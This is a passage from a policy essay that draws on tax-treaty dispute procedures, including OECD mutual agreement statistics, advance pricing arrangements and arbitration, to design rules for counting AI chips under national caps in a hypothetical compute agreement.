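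Some compute agreements would not make states reluctant to count chips. If the draft treaty's council limited world chip production, the parties might allocate that production, or votes, in proportion to the chips each already has. Suppose H and O divide 600,000 new units this way.

| Who counts the cluster | H against its cap | O against its cap | New units for H | New units for O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
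| H alone | 30,000 over | 80,000 spare | 140,000 | 460,000 |
| O alone | 70,000 spare | 20,000 over | 90,000 | 510,000 |
| Both | 30,000 over | 20,000 over | about 129,200 | about 470,800 |
| Neither | 70,000 spare | 80,000 spare | about 98,200 | about 501,800 |

If only the caps matter, each state does best by leaving the cluster out, whatever the other does, but if only the new production matters, each does best by counting it. In the second case, H gains about 40,000 units by counting the cluster and O gains about 10,000, because the cluster is a large part of H's stock and a small part of O's.

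An agreement with both a cap and a production share should use the same chip count for both. Otherwise H could claim the cluster when the parties divide production and disown it when inspectors check the caps. Even with a single count, a state far below its cap could gain by overstating its chips, and a state close to its cap could gain by leaving some out. But reviewers would know which way each government was likely to misreport and where to look first.

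### Who would complain

Tax treaties rely on taxpayers to complain when they are taxed twice, which they have good reason to do. As the UN committee's paper points out, a taxpayer who pays nothing is unlikely to ask the two governments to negotiate. The Commission named such negotiations as one way to resolve the McDonald's mismatch, but the company had nothing to gain from them and Luxembourg was content with its ruling.

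The pressure came from people outside the treaty. The Commission started asking Luxembourg about its tax rulings in 2013, trade unions supplied information about McDonald's, and leaked documents known as LuxLeaks let investigators compare the company's treatment with that of others. Even so, more than nine years passed between the second ruling and the Commission's decision. The Commission could investigate under state-aid law, but it ordered no recovery of tax because the treaty gave Luxembourg a defence.

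If H and O both leave out the cluster, O's company keeps its rental income and U's developer keeps its computing power. Neither government has a reason to object, since each appears to have room for more chips. A third state, K, loses out because it has stayed within its own cap and now faces rivals with more computing power than they report. K may never find out, because even if it knows the data centre exists, it may not know whether H's total includes it.

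K could complain under the draft treaty's article on disputes if it knew enough. A compute agreement would also need a technical body that, like the Commission, looks for gaps on its own initiative. The body would compare owners' lists of foreign chips with the hosts' registers. Finally, the agreement would need a rule for deciding which state's total an uncounted chip belongs in. Without one, K could prove that the cluster was missing from both totals but could not say whose total was wrong.

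K would also have a stronger complaint than a state objecting to an ordinary tax holiday. A source state that waives its tax mostly gives up its own revenue, but if H leaves foreign clusters uncounted to attract data centres, it relaxes a limit that K accepted partly because H and O had accepted it too.

### A default for chips that nobody counts

The tax fallbacks suggest an order, with the host state first and the owner state next. The rule could read as follows:

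1. If no party has counted a chip by the reporting date, the technical body adds it to the total of the party where the chip is.
2. If the chip is outside the agreement's territory, or nobody can establish where it is, the technical body adds it to the total of the party where the owner's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.
3. A party must report every chip that its companies own abroad. It can leave one out of its total only with confirmation that another party has counted it.

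The host comes first, as in the tie-breaker, so the cluster counts toward H's total whether both states claim it or neither does, and H gains nothing by staying silent. The next step looks to who owns the cluster, whereas the tie-breaker looks to who controls it. Establishing control may require evidence from inside the host state, while O can demand ownership records from a company at home.

The technical body has to apply the first step automatically. Under the minimum tax, S knows that another state may collect the 10 if S doesn't, so S might as well collect it. A cap reverses that incentive, because if the cluster passed to O whenever H failed to count it, H could take 100,000 chips off its own count by doing nothing. The second step should therefore apply only when the host is outside the agreement or unknown, not when a member refuses to count the chips.

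In the seven-building example, O would list the 100,000 chips it had left out and ask for confirmation. H would have registered none of them, so the technical body would find no match and would add the cluster to H's total, putting H over its cap. H might object that the buildings were too small for the agreement to cover, and the parties could change the threshold for future counts, but the chips would stay in H's total in the meantime.

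The third step requires some paperwork from O, as the credit method does. It borrows Luxembourg's confirmation but uses a stricter test. Luxembourg asks only whether the other state recognises the branch, and a host could recognise a data centre without counting any of the chips in it. The confirmation should therefore list the chips' serial numbers. The rule also depends on O's company declaring what it owns, so inspectors would still have to find chips that somebody deliberately hides.

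### If the host has not signed

Suppose H never joins. It has no cap and admits no inspectors, and under a plain location rule O's company could build there without limit. The default counts the cluster toward O's total, which rises to 1,020,000, 20,000 over O's cap. Moving chips back to O would not help, because they would still count for O. O's company could shut down 20,000 chips or move them to a member state with room under its cap, where they would count for that state instead.

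This gives O a reason to steer its companies towards member states, because a chip in H counts against O's cap just as a chip at home does, while a chip in a member state does not. O would also want H to join, since that would move the whole cluster out of O's total. H would be less eager, because it would exceed its cap of 250,000 from the first day. It would probably ask for at least 280,000, and the other members would have to decide whether access for inspectors was worth the extra 30,000.

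The evidence would be weaker than for a cluster in a member state. O could demand purchase records and serial numbers from its company, but inspectors couldn't visit the buildings to check that the chips were still there. The agreement could keep every chip in O's total until the company proved that it had destroyed, sold or moved it. This rule may overstate O's stock, though O can avoid the problem by discouraging its companies from building where inspectors can't go.

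O might also ask for an exemption, arguing that its licensing system already controls what its companies do abroad. This resembles the case for exempting US groups from parts of the minimum tax. If the other members agreed, O would report 920,000 again and no state would count the 100,000 chips in H. Or O might have promised H in an older investment treaty not to restrict data centres there. An exception for such promises would reopen the gap, as the EU's exception for treaties with outside countries can. The compute agreement should require O to count the chips anyway and leave it to O to renegotiate with H if the obligations clash.

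A sale would be harder to deal with. If O's company sold the cluster to a firm in H and rented it back, both the host and the owner would be outside the agreement. A third step could assign the chips to the user state, which would now be O. If U's developer instead rented the cluster directly from the new owner, the chips would count for U, provided that U was a member and could find out how much computing power its developer was renting.

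If U is also outside the agreement, no member has a connection to the cluster. The minimum tax divides any remaining tax among the other states where the group operates, and those states usually welcome the money. Members of a compute agreement would instead be dividing a burden, since each would lose room under its cap for chips it could neither inspect nor switch off, and few governments would agree to that. Members could refuse to sell H more chips, or agree to lower their own caps if the stock outside grew too large, but the 100,000 chips already in H would remain uncounted.

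## How the mutual agreement procedure works

Rules on tie-breakers, relief and missing income leave some disputes open, such as when two tax offices disagree about a price. Tax treaties send these cases to the competent authorities, who negotiate under Article 25 of the OECD Model. Its first two paragraphs cover a complaint from an individual taxpayer. The third lets the authorities settle general questions, and the fourth lets them contact each other directly rather than through diplomats.

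### One disputed sale, from complaint to refund

In the machine sale between sister companies, A's tax office raised the price from 60 to 80, so the two states together taxed a profit of 70 although the group had earned 50. Suppose these figures are in millions of euros, A's tax rate is 25 per cent and B's is 20 per cent. A's correction raises the group's tax on the sale from 10.5 million to 15.5 million. The sale took place in 2024, and A sent its assessment in March 2027.

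Under Article 25(1), a company can complain once it reasonably believes that a state's action has led, or probably will lead, to tax that the treaty doesn't allow. It does not have to prove this or go to court first. It has three years from the first notice of the action, so the group has until March 2030. The OECD asks officials to resolve doubts about the deadline in the taxpayer's favour. The three years keep running during a court case, so a company that prefers to sue first can file a "protective" request, which officials don't act on until the company asks them to.

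Since 2017 the Model has let taxpayers complain to either state's authority, whereas under many older treaties they must complain to the state where they are resident. An authority can refuse to admit a complaint only if it went to the wrong authority, came too late, or concerns a taxpayer or years the treaty does not cover. Officials then quickly check whether the complaint has any basis. If the answer depends on a debatable reading of the treaty, the case should go ahead.

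The authority that received the request next considers whether it can solve the problem alone. A could withdraw its correction, or B could accept the price of 80 and lower its taxable profit to 20. Either would bring the total taxed profit back to 50. A partial concession would leave some profit taxed twice. The OECD's 2026 manual sets a target of four months for this decision, counted from when the authority has a complete request and all the information it needs. If unrelated companies might have paid anything from 55 to 85 for the machine, the group's price of 60 was already acceptable, and A should generally withdraw its correction.

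Few cases end at this stage. In a survey for the manual, some authorities complained that others start negotiations without first considering relief, then withdraw the whole correction during them. Some countries' laws also prevent an authority from giving relief on its own after a domestic deadline. For these countries, the OECD suggests a short procedure in which the other authority formally agrees to the relief.

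If neither state gives way, the two authorities have to negotiate. A's authority normally writes the first position paper, because A's tax office made the correction. The paper sets out the facts, the amounts, the law and a proposed solution. B replies with the points it accepts, the points it disputes and any counterproposal. Under the OECD's test, a paper is fair if the authority that wrote it would accept the same position from the other side. Officials like to have the papers about a month before they meet, and at the meeting they should agree on the facts before they discuss the pricing method. They settle some simpler cases by email.

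The companies supply information but do not attend the talks or see the position papers.

Suppose the authorities settle on a price of 72. A then taxes a profit of 22 and B a profit of 28, for a total of 50. The group can accept or refuse this result. The OECD expects companies to accept a result that fully removes the tax they complained about, but a group that still thinks 60 is the right price might go to court to save another 0.6 million. If the group accepts, A gives up 2 million in tax and B gives up 2.4 million, and the total tax falls to 11.1 million.

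By then B's law may no longer allow refunds for 2024. Article 25(2) overrides such time limits and requires both states to carry out the agreement. States that dislike this can instead agree on a deadline for the initial correction, so that A cannot reopen a sale after it is too late for B to respond.

### What the duty to "endeavour" requires

Article 25(2) requires the authorities to "endeavour" to resolve the case. They must discuss its merits promptly and in good faith, but they do not have to reach agreement. They start from the treaty and their domestic law, and if applying these strictly does not lead to agreement, they can also consider what would be fair. A briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, warns taxpayers that full relief is not guaranteed, though only 4 per cent of the cases closed in 2024 ended without agreement. Some treaties provide for arbitration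 if the talks fail.

A state can fail in this duty without refusing to meet. The OECD describes countries that accepted every transfer-pricing complaint for review but had no law or policy that let officials resolve one. In others, officials could not reduce the income a taxpayer had declared, even when this was the only way to end the double taxation. Some countries closed every case after a fixed period, even if the two sides were close to agreement.

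The authorities can stop when both agree that further talks are useless. In exceptional cases, one can stop alone after trying for a long time. They can also pause while the taxpayer is actively fighting the same point in court. If A's courts give a final judgment that A's officials have to follow, the officials should still send the judgment to B and ask B to adjust its own figure.

### Who negotiates, and who checks them

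In 2015 the OECD and the G20 group of large economies published a plan to keep companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries, known as the BEPS (base erosion and profit shifting) project. Action 14 of the plan dealt with disputes, partly because governments expected the other measures to cause more of them, and set a minimum standard of 21 elements. Participating countries must put the full procedure in their treaties, admit eligible cases, publish instructions for taxpayers, give their competent authority enough staff and carry out the agreements it reaches. They must also aim to close cases within 24 months on average.

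Governments check each other's compliance through peer review. Reviewers compare a country's treaties, rules and case records with the standard, recommend changes and later check whether the country has made them. Two authorities could each report the same case, so it could be counted twice. For cases that began after 2015, treaty partners have to match their entries, including the start date and the outcome, which removes most of the duplicates.

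Under the minimum standard, negotiators must be able to settle a case without approval from the auditors who made the correction, and their superiors must not judge them by how much revenue they keep. Under the 2026 manual, nobody who worked on the audit, including its economic analysis, should handle the same case in the negotiations, and no supervisor should take an active part in both. An auditor who has spent a year arguing that a machine was worth 80 is poorly placed to consider whether it was worth 70. The manual does allow auditors to attend part of a meeting to clarify facts if both authorities agree.

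Negotiators also shouldn't repeat an audit to find better support for its corrections. In one case from the survey, a tax administration had corrected the accounts of many companies after properly examining only a handful. Its competent authority withdrew the corrections for the companies that hadn't been properly examined. Taxpayers cause some of these problems. Authorities reported that companies had refused to give auditors information and then gave it to the other state's negotiators.

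The manual contains 59 best practices. The OECD (2026) calls them aspirational, and the peer reviews do not cover whether countries follow them. PwC Legal's *The New OECD MEMAP* (2026) nonetheless cautions against giving too much weight to the manual's non-binding status, since competent authorities wrote it for their own use.

The mutual agreement procedure is often slow and costly, and it requires administrative capacity that many countries lack, according to ICTD, a research centre on tax in lower-income countries. The OECD suggests that an experienced tax authority can offer to write the first position paper for a less experienced one. This would save time, but it would also let the more experienced authority frame the dispute.

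### Settling a question before it becomes a case

Article 25(3) lets the authorities resolve doubts about a treaty without waiting for a taxpayer to complain. They might define an unclear term or decide how to treat a whole group of taxpayers. A general agreement of this kind can guide officials in every similar case, whereas a settlement under the first two paragraphs decides one taxpayer's case. The OECD cites a framework that India and the United States agreed in January 2015 for disputes over software development and IT services. Within a year the two countries had used it to resolve more than 100 cases.

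Authorities often publish these agreements, but they may keep a compromise private if companies could exploit it. The same paragraph lets the authorities consult about double taxation that the treaty doesn't cover, but only as far as their domestic laws or other treaties allow.

Many states also treat Article 25(3) as the legal basis for advance pricing arrangements. A company describes its planned dealings within the group, and the authorities agree on how to price them for a set number of years. They normally agree on a method rather than a price, and list the assumptions behind it. For the machine, A and B might agree that the manufacturer should earn a profit of 40 to 50 per cent on its costs. At a cost of 50, any price from 70 to 75 would be acceptable. If the cost rose to 60, the range would be 84 to 90. If the company in B started designing the machines as well as selling them, the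 authorities would have to reconsider the method.

A company can make such an arrangement with one state alone, but the other state can still reject the price. Action 14 requires countries with a bilateral programme to extend arrangements to earlier years in appropriate cases, so one agreement can settle an existing dispute and prevent a future one.

### A procedure for disputed chips

A compute agreement could adopt most of this procedure, but more parties would need the right to open a case. In tax, the taxpayer opens the case because the taxpayer has paid twice. With chips, H and O both have caps at stake, so either should be able to open a case. O's company should be able to as well, because it may have to switch off chips if H counts the whole cluster. The technical body would have to open cases where the error benefits everyone involved, such as when both states have left the same chips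 out of their counts.

Three years is too long to wait for a complaint about a double count, since an operator could have replaced many of the chips by then. Ninety days from the publication of the totals may be enough, and states would update their registers at the same interval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Complaints about a counting gap should have no deadline, because otherwise H and O could make the gap permanent by keeping quiet until the deadline passed.

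The stage at which one state acts alone also needs to change. A tax authority gives relief by giving up a claim, and at worst loses some revenue. But if H and O each gave up their claim to the cluster on the same day, no state would count it. A state should therefore need the same confirmation to remove any chips from its total that O needs to leave out chips abroad. In the example, neither H nor O can end the case alone, since neither has room for the whole cluster.

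The two authorities would then exchange evidence:

- the serial numbers and models of the chips, with a rating for each model from a common table;
- inspection reports from the site;
- the owner's corporate records;
- the rental contract with U's developer;
- logs of who operates the cluster and can shut it down.

O's company should have to give both authorities the same papers, so that it cannot tell H that engineers in O run the cluster and tell O the opposite. The authorities would agree on the number of chips before they discussed which state should count them. Inspectors could explain their count but would take no part in the negotiations. Governments should not reward negotiators for keeping chips out of the national total, just as Action 14 forbids judging tax negotiators by revenue.

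The confidentiality of the tax procedure is harder to copy. Tax authorities keep the details of individual cases secret, and other countries rarely have much reason to object. But K, which has kept to its own cap, has a direct interest in what H and O agree. The technical body should therefore publish how many units each state took and on what grounds. K does not need the rental contract or a plan of the building.

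If U also has to count the computing power its developer rents, two separate settlements could conflict. H and O might agree to count 60,000 and 40,000 units, and O and U might then agree that U should count the whole cluster of 100,000. O would remove its 40,000, but H would still count 60,000, so the total would be 160,000. The OECD advises tax authorities in this position to aim for one agreement among all the states or a coordinated set of bilateral ones, and to keep the third authority informed. For chips, the technical body should refuse to register any settlement until the shares of all three states add up to 100,000.

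### How H and O could divide the cluster

Under the ordered test for chips, the cluster belongs to H alone and puts H over its cap. Suppose the agreement lets the authorities divide a cluster when this happens. H has room for at most 70,000 of the units and O for at most 80,000. If H takes *x* units, O takes 100,000 − *x*, and both stay within their caps as long as:

20,000 ≤ *x* ≤ 70,000

| H takes | O takes | H's total | Room left for H | O's total | Room left for O |
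|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 45,000 | 55,000 | 225,000 | 25,000 | 975,000 | 25,000 |
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 240,000 | 10,000 | 960,000 | 40,000 |
| 70,000 | 30,000 | 250,000 | 0 | 950,000 | 50,000 |

Each of these splits gives a combined total of 1,200,000 units and leaves room for 50,000 more. H and O are bargaining over who gets that room. If the cluster had 160,000 units, they could take only 150,000 between them, and the company would have to remove 10,000 whatever they agreed.

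Several formulas look fair but give different answers. Leaving both states with equal room under their caps assigns H 45,000 units. Dividing the cluster in proportion to the caps, one to four, assigns H only 20,000 and leaves all the spare room with H. O would prefer H to take 70,000. If H has to count the whole cluster until they agree, O can probably get close to 70,000, because H is over its cap and O is in no hurry. O might also ask to be paid for taking a larger share, so the drafters would have to decide whether to allow payments.

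Whatever the authorities choose, the technical body should reject a split that puts either state over its cap.

### Whether a bargain is still a count

Bargaining can produce a count that doesn't match the facts. If H and O split the 100,000-unit cluster 60/40, H reports 240,000 units, but inspectors find 280,000 on its territory. The 40,000 units counted for O have the same owner, location and user as the 60,000 counted for H. H could seize the entire cluster in a crisis, so a government that relied on H's reported total would underestimate what H could do.

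Trades across cases would make this worse. O might offer to take 50,000 units of the cluster instead of 40,000 if H takes 10,000 more in an unrelated dispute. Neither result would follow from the evidence in its own case. The OECD rejects such trades in tax and wants authorities to decide each case on its merits. If A gave way on the machine because B had given way on another group's software, one group would pay less tax and the other would pay more, for reasons unrelated to their own cases.

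The reply is that the combined total stays correct, because the trade would move 10,000 units each way and H and O have 1,200,000 units between them under every split in the table. If the agreement is meant to limit the world's computing power, it makes no difference to K which of the two reports the units. Bargaining also lets H keep a working cluster that a strict site rule would force it to break up.

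That reply is persuasive for the joint ceiling, but not for the separate caps. Perhaps K signed because H is its neighbour and a cap of 250,000 seemed acceptable. If O used all the spare room under its own cap to take over units from H, H could host 330,000. The total would still be correct, but K would have lost what it bargained for. The agreement could limit how many units other states may take over from one host, and the technical body could publish two figures for each state, which for H would be 280,000 units on its territory and 240,000 counted against its cap.

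Trades across cases are harder to recommend. They save the negotiators some effort, but nobody can tell from one settlement how the next similar case should be decided. If H and O keep disagreeing about whether neighbouring buildings form a single cluster, a general agreement like those under Article 25(3) would settle the question for all their data centres.

### Agreeing before anyone builds

A chip version of an advance pricing arrangement would settle how a data centre's chips are divided between the states before the centre is built. O's company would tell both authorities where it planned to build, how many chips it would install, who would operate them and who was likely to rent them. The authorities would then agree on each state's share for a set number of years.

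Changes are much easier to make at this stage. If H has room for only 70,000 units and O will not take the rest, the company can build a smaller cluster or choose another site. H is also in a stronger position than it would be later, because it can still refuse permission to build. Once the chips are running in H, O can wait.

The authorities would have to plan for growth. Suppose they agree on 60 per cent for H and 40 per cent for O, and the company later expands the cluster to 120,000 units. H's share would then be 72,000 units, 2,000 over its cap. If they had fixed H's share at 60,000 units and given O the remainder, O would take 60,000 and still have room for 20,000 more. A percentage might work better with other caps, so the arrangement should state a maximum size and require new talks before the company exceeds it. A sale of the cluster or a change of operator should also reopen the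 talks. The arrangement should lapse if construction has not begun within, say, two years, so that a company cannot reserve room under two caps for a building that may never be built.

H might want to make such an arrangement with the company alone. A one-sided pricing arrangement leaves the company at risk of paying tax twice. With chips, the risk would fall on the other parties, because if H promised to count only 60,000 units and O had agreed to nothing, no state would count the remaining 40,000.

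## How long cases take, and what is counted meanwhile

An advance arrangement for a data centre is of little use if the company can finish building before the two authorities have finished negotiating. The OECD's *Mutual Agreement Procedure Statistics* put the average time for cases closed in 2025 at 30.29 months for transfer pricing and 22.58 months for all other cases, such as disputes over residence. If a chip dispute took as long as a transfer pricing case, H and O would report provisional totals for about two and a half years, and those totals could matter more than the final settlement.

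### The 2025 figures

The OECD published these statistics on 4 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *OECD 2025 MAP And APA Statistics Published* (2026).

| | Transfer pricing | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending at the start of 2025 | 3,160 | 3,033 | 6,193 |
| Started | 1,236 | 1,656 | 2,892 |
| Closed | 1,187 | 1,784 | 2,971 |
| Pending at the end of 2025 | 3,209 | 2,905 | 6,114 |

Authorities closed 17.6 per cent more cases in 2025 than in 2024, which Legal 500 calls a record. *OECD victim of own success with MAPs*, a 2025 article in International Tax Review, reports an OECD official's warning that closures were not keeping pace with new cases. Over 2025 as a whole, closures kept pace except in transfer pricing, where the backlog grew by 49 cases.

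The transfer-pricing average has stayed within a narrow range: 28.9 months in the OECD's *2022 Mutual Agreement Procedure Statistics*, 32 in 2023 and 30.9 in 2024. The average for other cases rose from 22.17 months in 2022 to 24.5 in 2024 before falling again.

The OECD announced that in 2024 the authorities fully resolved 76 per cent of the cases they closed and ended 4 per cent without agreement. New transfer-pricing cases rose by 29 per cent that year and other new cases by 8 per cent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Sees Boom in New Tax Dispute Resolution Cases Worldwide* (2025).

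Some of these statistics count each case twice. BDO gives 1,265 new transfer-pricing cases for 2024, while Pinner (2025), in *OECD Reports Sharp Uptick In Transfer Pricing Dispute Cases*, gives more than 2,500. Pinner's figure is about twice BDO's, probably because it adds up every state's own report, and each case appears in two of them. The OECD's main totals for newer cases avoid double counting, but its charts of long-term trends do not.

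### What the average leaves out

Under the OECD's *Mutual Agreement Procedure Statistics Reporting Framework* (2023), the authority that receives a complaint should notify the other state's authority within four weeks. The case officially begins one week after that notice or five weeks after the complaint arrived, whichever is earlier. If papers are missing and the authority asks for them within three months, the case begins only when they arrive. It ends when the authority writes to the taxpayer with the outcome, which happens before any refund, or when the taxpayer withdraws.

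A's assessment of the 2024 machine sale arrived in March 2027. If the group complained at once and the case took the average time, the letter would come around November 2029, roughly five years after the sale. If the group used its full three years to complain, the letter would come in late 2032.

The 24-month target is also an average, so a state can meet it and still have some very old disputes. An authority that closes nine cases in 12 months each and one in 120 months has an average of 22.8 months. The average covers only closed cases, so clearing a backlog makes an authority look slower. If this authority left its old case open, its average would be 12 months.

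Something like this may have happened in the United States. The average time to close a transfer-pricing case there rose from 28.5 months in 2023 to 39.6 in 2024, according to EY's *OECD's 2024 Mutual Agreement Procedure statistics show increase in US cases closed* (2025). In 2024 the country also closed 290 cases of all kinds, up from 245, and cut its stock of cases from before 2016 from 47 to 12. The OECD named it the most improved jurisdiction. EY attributes the longer average to complexity and sustained demand, which may also be right. In Ireland, by contrast, the transfer-pricing average fell by seven months in 2025, to 28.29, while pending transfer-pricing cases rose from 97 to 116, according to Legal 500.

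The age of the pending cases gives a better idea of the worst delays. At the end of 2025, 56 per cent were less than two years old, but 20.4 per cent, or about 1,250 cases, had been open for more than four years, and nearly 600 of those for more than six. The 4 per cent that ended without agreement may understate how often authorities fail to agree, since they can leave a case open instead.

### Why cases take so long

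Cases take a long time partly because the facts are hard to settle, and reasonable officials can disagree for years about what unrelated companies would have paid. The OECD measures progress by dividing the number of cases closed in a year by the number open at the start of the year plus half the number of new cases. Worldwide, this ratio was 31 per cent for transfer pricing cases and 46 per cent for other cases in 2025.

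Bargaining between authorities also adds time. Cases that one authority ended alone, by giving relief or rejecting the complaint, took 11.12 months on average in 2025, against 25.52 for those that went on to the second stage, where the authorities bargain. These figures are rough because states don't have to match them with their partners'. For transfer pricing cases, the averages for the two stages are 10.97 and 26.79 months. Both are lower than the overall transfer pricing average of 30.29, so the OECD must have calculated the stage averages differently. Still, 11 months is far above the OECD manual's four-month target for deciding on relief.

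Evidence that short staffing slows cases is thin, though people often blame it. EY warned that job losses at the US tax authority and a government shutdown might slow American cases in 2025 and 2026, but did not measure the effect. Le360's *Règlement des différends fiscaux à l’amiable* covers an OECD review of Morocco, where closed cases took 33.31 months on average and only two of nine ended in full relief. The OECD told Morocco to find the staff and training it needs "without delay", particularly for old cases.

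The review suggests that more staff would solve only some of Morocco's problems. Its treaty partners complained of poor communication and late position papers. Morocco replied that it was waiting for their papers too, that several files lacked documents, and that officials were still debating what some treaty provisions meant. In some cases the two sides' positions were irreconcilable. Morocco also said it met the 24-month target, counting only cases from after 2018.

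A few offices handle much of the work, so a slowdown in one of them delays cases with dozens of treaty partners. At the start of 2018, Germany had 1,241 pending cases, the United States 1,005, France 885 and India 778, according to Mondaq. Together they had 3,909, or 56 per cent of the world total of 6,924 given in International Tax Review's *OECD statistics show continued effectiveness of MAP cases globally and in US*. Both totals count some cases twice, so the true share could be higher or lower. At the end of 2024, the United States had 701 open cases, about 11 per cent of the world's.

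Concentration also makes it possible to clear many cases at once. The 2015 framework let India and the United States resolve more than 100 software and IT cases within a year. Once officials agree on the method, each remaining case is mostly a matter of applying it to one company's accounts. In its awards for 2024, the OECD also praised India and Japan for handling their joint caseload efficiently, but its announcement does not describe how they did it. Arbitration may help as well. EY's *OECD holds Tax Certainty Day addressing MAP developments* (2023) reports that OECD speakers described progress on timeliness, especially where arbitration exists.

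Chip disputes would probably be concentrated too, since most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. O's authority might have one case with H and 15 with other hosts, all about the same company and the same type of rental contract. Settling them one at a time would waste effort.

### Thirty months in the life of a cluster

U's developer could finish ten 90-day training runs on the cluster before a 30-month dispute ended. At half speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 3.9 × 10^27 operations in that time, nearly 4,000 times the draft treaty's ceiling for a single run.

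The chips would also age during a dispute. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and its next generation, Blackwell, in March 2024. A dispute of average length that began with the first announcement would have ended about six months after the second. Older chips remain useful, but a cluster gives its user the greatest advantage while few others have anything as good. If the world's computing power doubled every year, the cluster's share of it would fall to less than a fifth of its original level by the end of the dispute.

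Advance arrangements take even longer in tax. The average time to grant one was 36.8 months in 2023, 39.6 in 2024 and 40.19 in 2025. Authorities granted 943 in 2025, according to Legal 500, and had 4,334 requests pending at the end of the year. More than 19 per cent of the requests closed in 2024 were rejected or ended without an agreement, up from 12 per cent the year before.

At that speed, a company that asked H and O to divide a planned cluster would wait more than three years for permission to start. It would probably build somewhere else, or build first and argue about the division later. H and O could instead have 90 days to respond, knowing that if they didn't, the company could go ahead under the provisional rule for disputed chips.

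### Who holds the money while a tax case is pending

States disagree about whether a taxpayer must pay disputed tax before the authorities will take its case. The OECD's commentary on Article 25 describes both positions and favours suspending collection, on terms at least as good as those a taxpayer would get by going to court. Many states would have to change their laws to allow this.

After the settlement of the machine sale, the group gets back 4.4 million euros. If it could have earned 5 per cent a year on that money, a 30-month wait cost it about 550,000 euros. Some states pay no interest on such refunds, or too little, so a group can receive the full refund and still lose money.

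Suspending collection shifts the cost of delay to the government. If A does not collect the extra 5 million euros it assessed, the group keeps that sum for 30 months and then owes A only 3 million under the settlement. Waiting for the 3 million it was owed costs A 375,000 euros at 5 per cent a year, unless it charges interest.

Whoever holds the disputed money gains from delay. The commentary warns that a government may be less willing to negotiate in good faith when it will probably have to refund tax it has already collected. Interest at a realistic rate removes most of the incentive to delay, because a refund with interest leaves both sides nearly where they would have been if the tax had never been collected.

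Computing power can't be returned in this way. If H has to switch off 30,000 chips and later wins the dispute, the developer can't recover the lost training. If nobody counted the chips and H later loses, the model trained on them still exists.

### Four provisional rules for the cluster

Suppose the dispute over the cluster lasts 30 months, both states obey their caps throughout, and each adds units until its provisional total reaches its cap. The joint ceiling is 1,250,000 units, and the actual stock at the start is 1,200,000.

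| Provisional rule | Chips switched off at the start | Real stock after both states fill their room | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count the cluster | 30,000 | 1,180,000 | Neither, but O can wait more easily |
| Neither counts it | 0 | 1,350,000 | Both |
| The host counts it | 30,000 | 1,250,000 | O |
| Each counts half | 0 | 1,250,000 | The state that expects to end up with more than half |

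Counting the cluster in both totals is the closest to ordinary tax practice, in which both states keep what they have assessed. Since both states start over their caps, this may hurry both governments more than the other options would, but the pressure is uneven. Every chip that H switches off in the cluster also comes off O's total. If H meets its cap this way, O has room for 10,000 more chips and H has none. O therefore does best to wait for H to act. H could retaliate by switching off 30,000 of its other chips instead, which would leave O 20,000 over its cap, but this would hurt H's own companies.

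Under this rule, the developer loses computing whatever the governments do. Running 30,000 fewer chips for 30 months means losing the equivalent of nine months of the whole cluster's computing. The joint ceiling has room for those chips, so the loss's only purpose is to put pressure on officials.

If neither state counts the cluster during the case, nobody involved has a reason to finish the case, because the cluster keeps running while both states keep building. Companies and governments would learn that a dispute keeps chips out of the totals for two and a half years, and they would start more disputes. When the case ended, the two states would have to remove 100,000 working chips between them, which would give them another reason to prolong it.

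Counting the whole cluster for the host protects the joint ceiling and requires knowing only where the chips are. But it puts the whole burden on H, which has to switch off or send away 30,000 chips on the first day, while O has 80,000 units of room and can start building at home. If O fills that room, it can no longer take any of the cluster, and the 60/40 split that both states could have accepted at the start becomes impossible unless O removes chips of its own. Delay therefore benefits O, which can use its room and then has a good excuse to refuse a share of the cluster.

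An equal split works best in the example. H reports 230,000 and O reports 970,000, both within their caps, and the developer keeps the whole cluster running. But that depends on the numbers. If the cluster had 160,000 units, an equal split would put H 10,000 over its cap and O exactly at its cap.

The larger problem is that an equal split rewards weak claims. H could dispute a cluster that the ordered test assigns to it alone and, without any real argument, remove half of that cluster from its total for 30 months. It could do the same with every other foreign-owned cluster on its territory. A split would be safer if it required either the consent of both states or an order from the technical body after a quick look at the evidence, rather than following automatically from a complaint.

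### Making delay cost both sides

The host rule is probably the best starting point, because a state can't lower its total by opening a dispute and the joint ceiling still holds. However, the rule needs an addition that gives O a reason not to delay.

One possibility is a refund in chips. Suppose H has counted the whole cluster for 30 months and the authorities then settle on 60,000 units for H and 40,000 for O. H has counted 40,000 too many. For the next 30 months, H could count 20,000 and O 80,000, before both returned to the agreed split. This would bring O exactly to its cap, so it would work only if O had built nothing in the meantime. H would also get back room in 2030 that it had needed in 2027, when the same number of chips was a larger share of the world's computing power. A fair refund would therefore have to be larger than the original loss, just as a tax refund can include interest,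 but O has no room under its cap for a larger one.

It would be simpler to freeze part of O's room under its cap at the start. While the case is open, O would have to leave 30,000 units unused, the same number that H has had to switch off. O could still add 50,000 chips at home. Whenever the two governments settled, O would have room for the 30,000 units that H cannot fit under its cap, and the developer could turn its chips back on. Until then, each state would lose the use of 30,000 units.

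H could abuse a freeze by filing a complaint just to hold back a competitor. The technical body should be able to dismiss a baseless claim within a few weeks, and H would lose the freeze if it missed a deadline or withheld its inspection records. O would lose more room if it did the same. Late papers have slowed Morocco's tax cases, and the authority that sends them late faces no automatic penalty. Chip negotiators could include one in their agreement.

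## Mandatory arbitration

Penalties for late papers can discourage delay, but H and O could meet every deadline and still disagree about the cluster. Tax authorities can face the same problem, because most treaties require them only to try to agree. Some treaties therefore let the taxpayer send the dispute to independent arbitrators after a fixed time. Lawyers call this mandatory arbitration, because neither government can refuse it once a case qualifies.

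### What starts an arbitration and whom it binds

The OECD added arbitration to its Model in 2008, as paragraph 5 of Article 25. If the authorities have not settled a complaint within two years of receiving the information they need, the taxpayer can ask in writing for arbitration of the unresolved issues. Unlike negotiation, arbitration is available only if a state's action has already resulted in tax that the treaty does not allow. It is also unavailable for any issue that a court or tribunal in either state has decided.

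The panel's decision binds both states, even if their domestic time limits for refunds have passed. The states carry it out through a mutual agreement. The taxpayer can reject that agreement after seeing the result, so only the states commit in advance.

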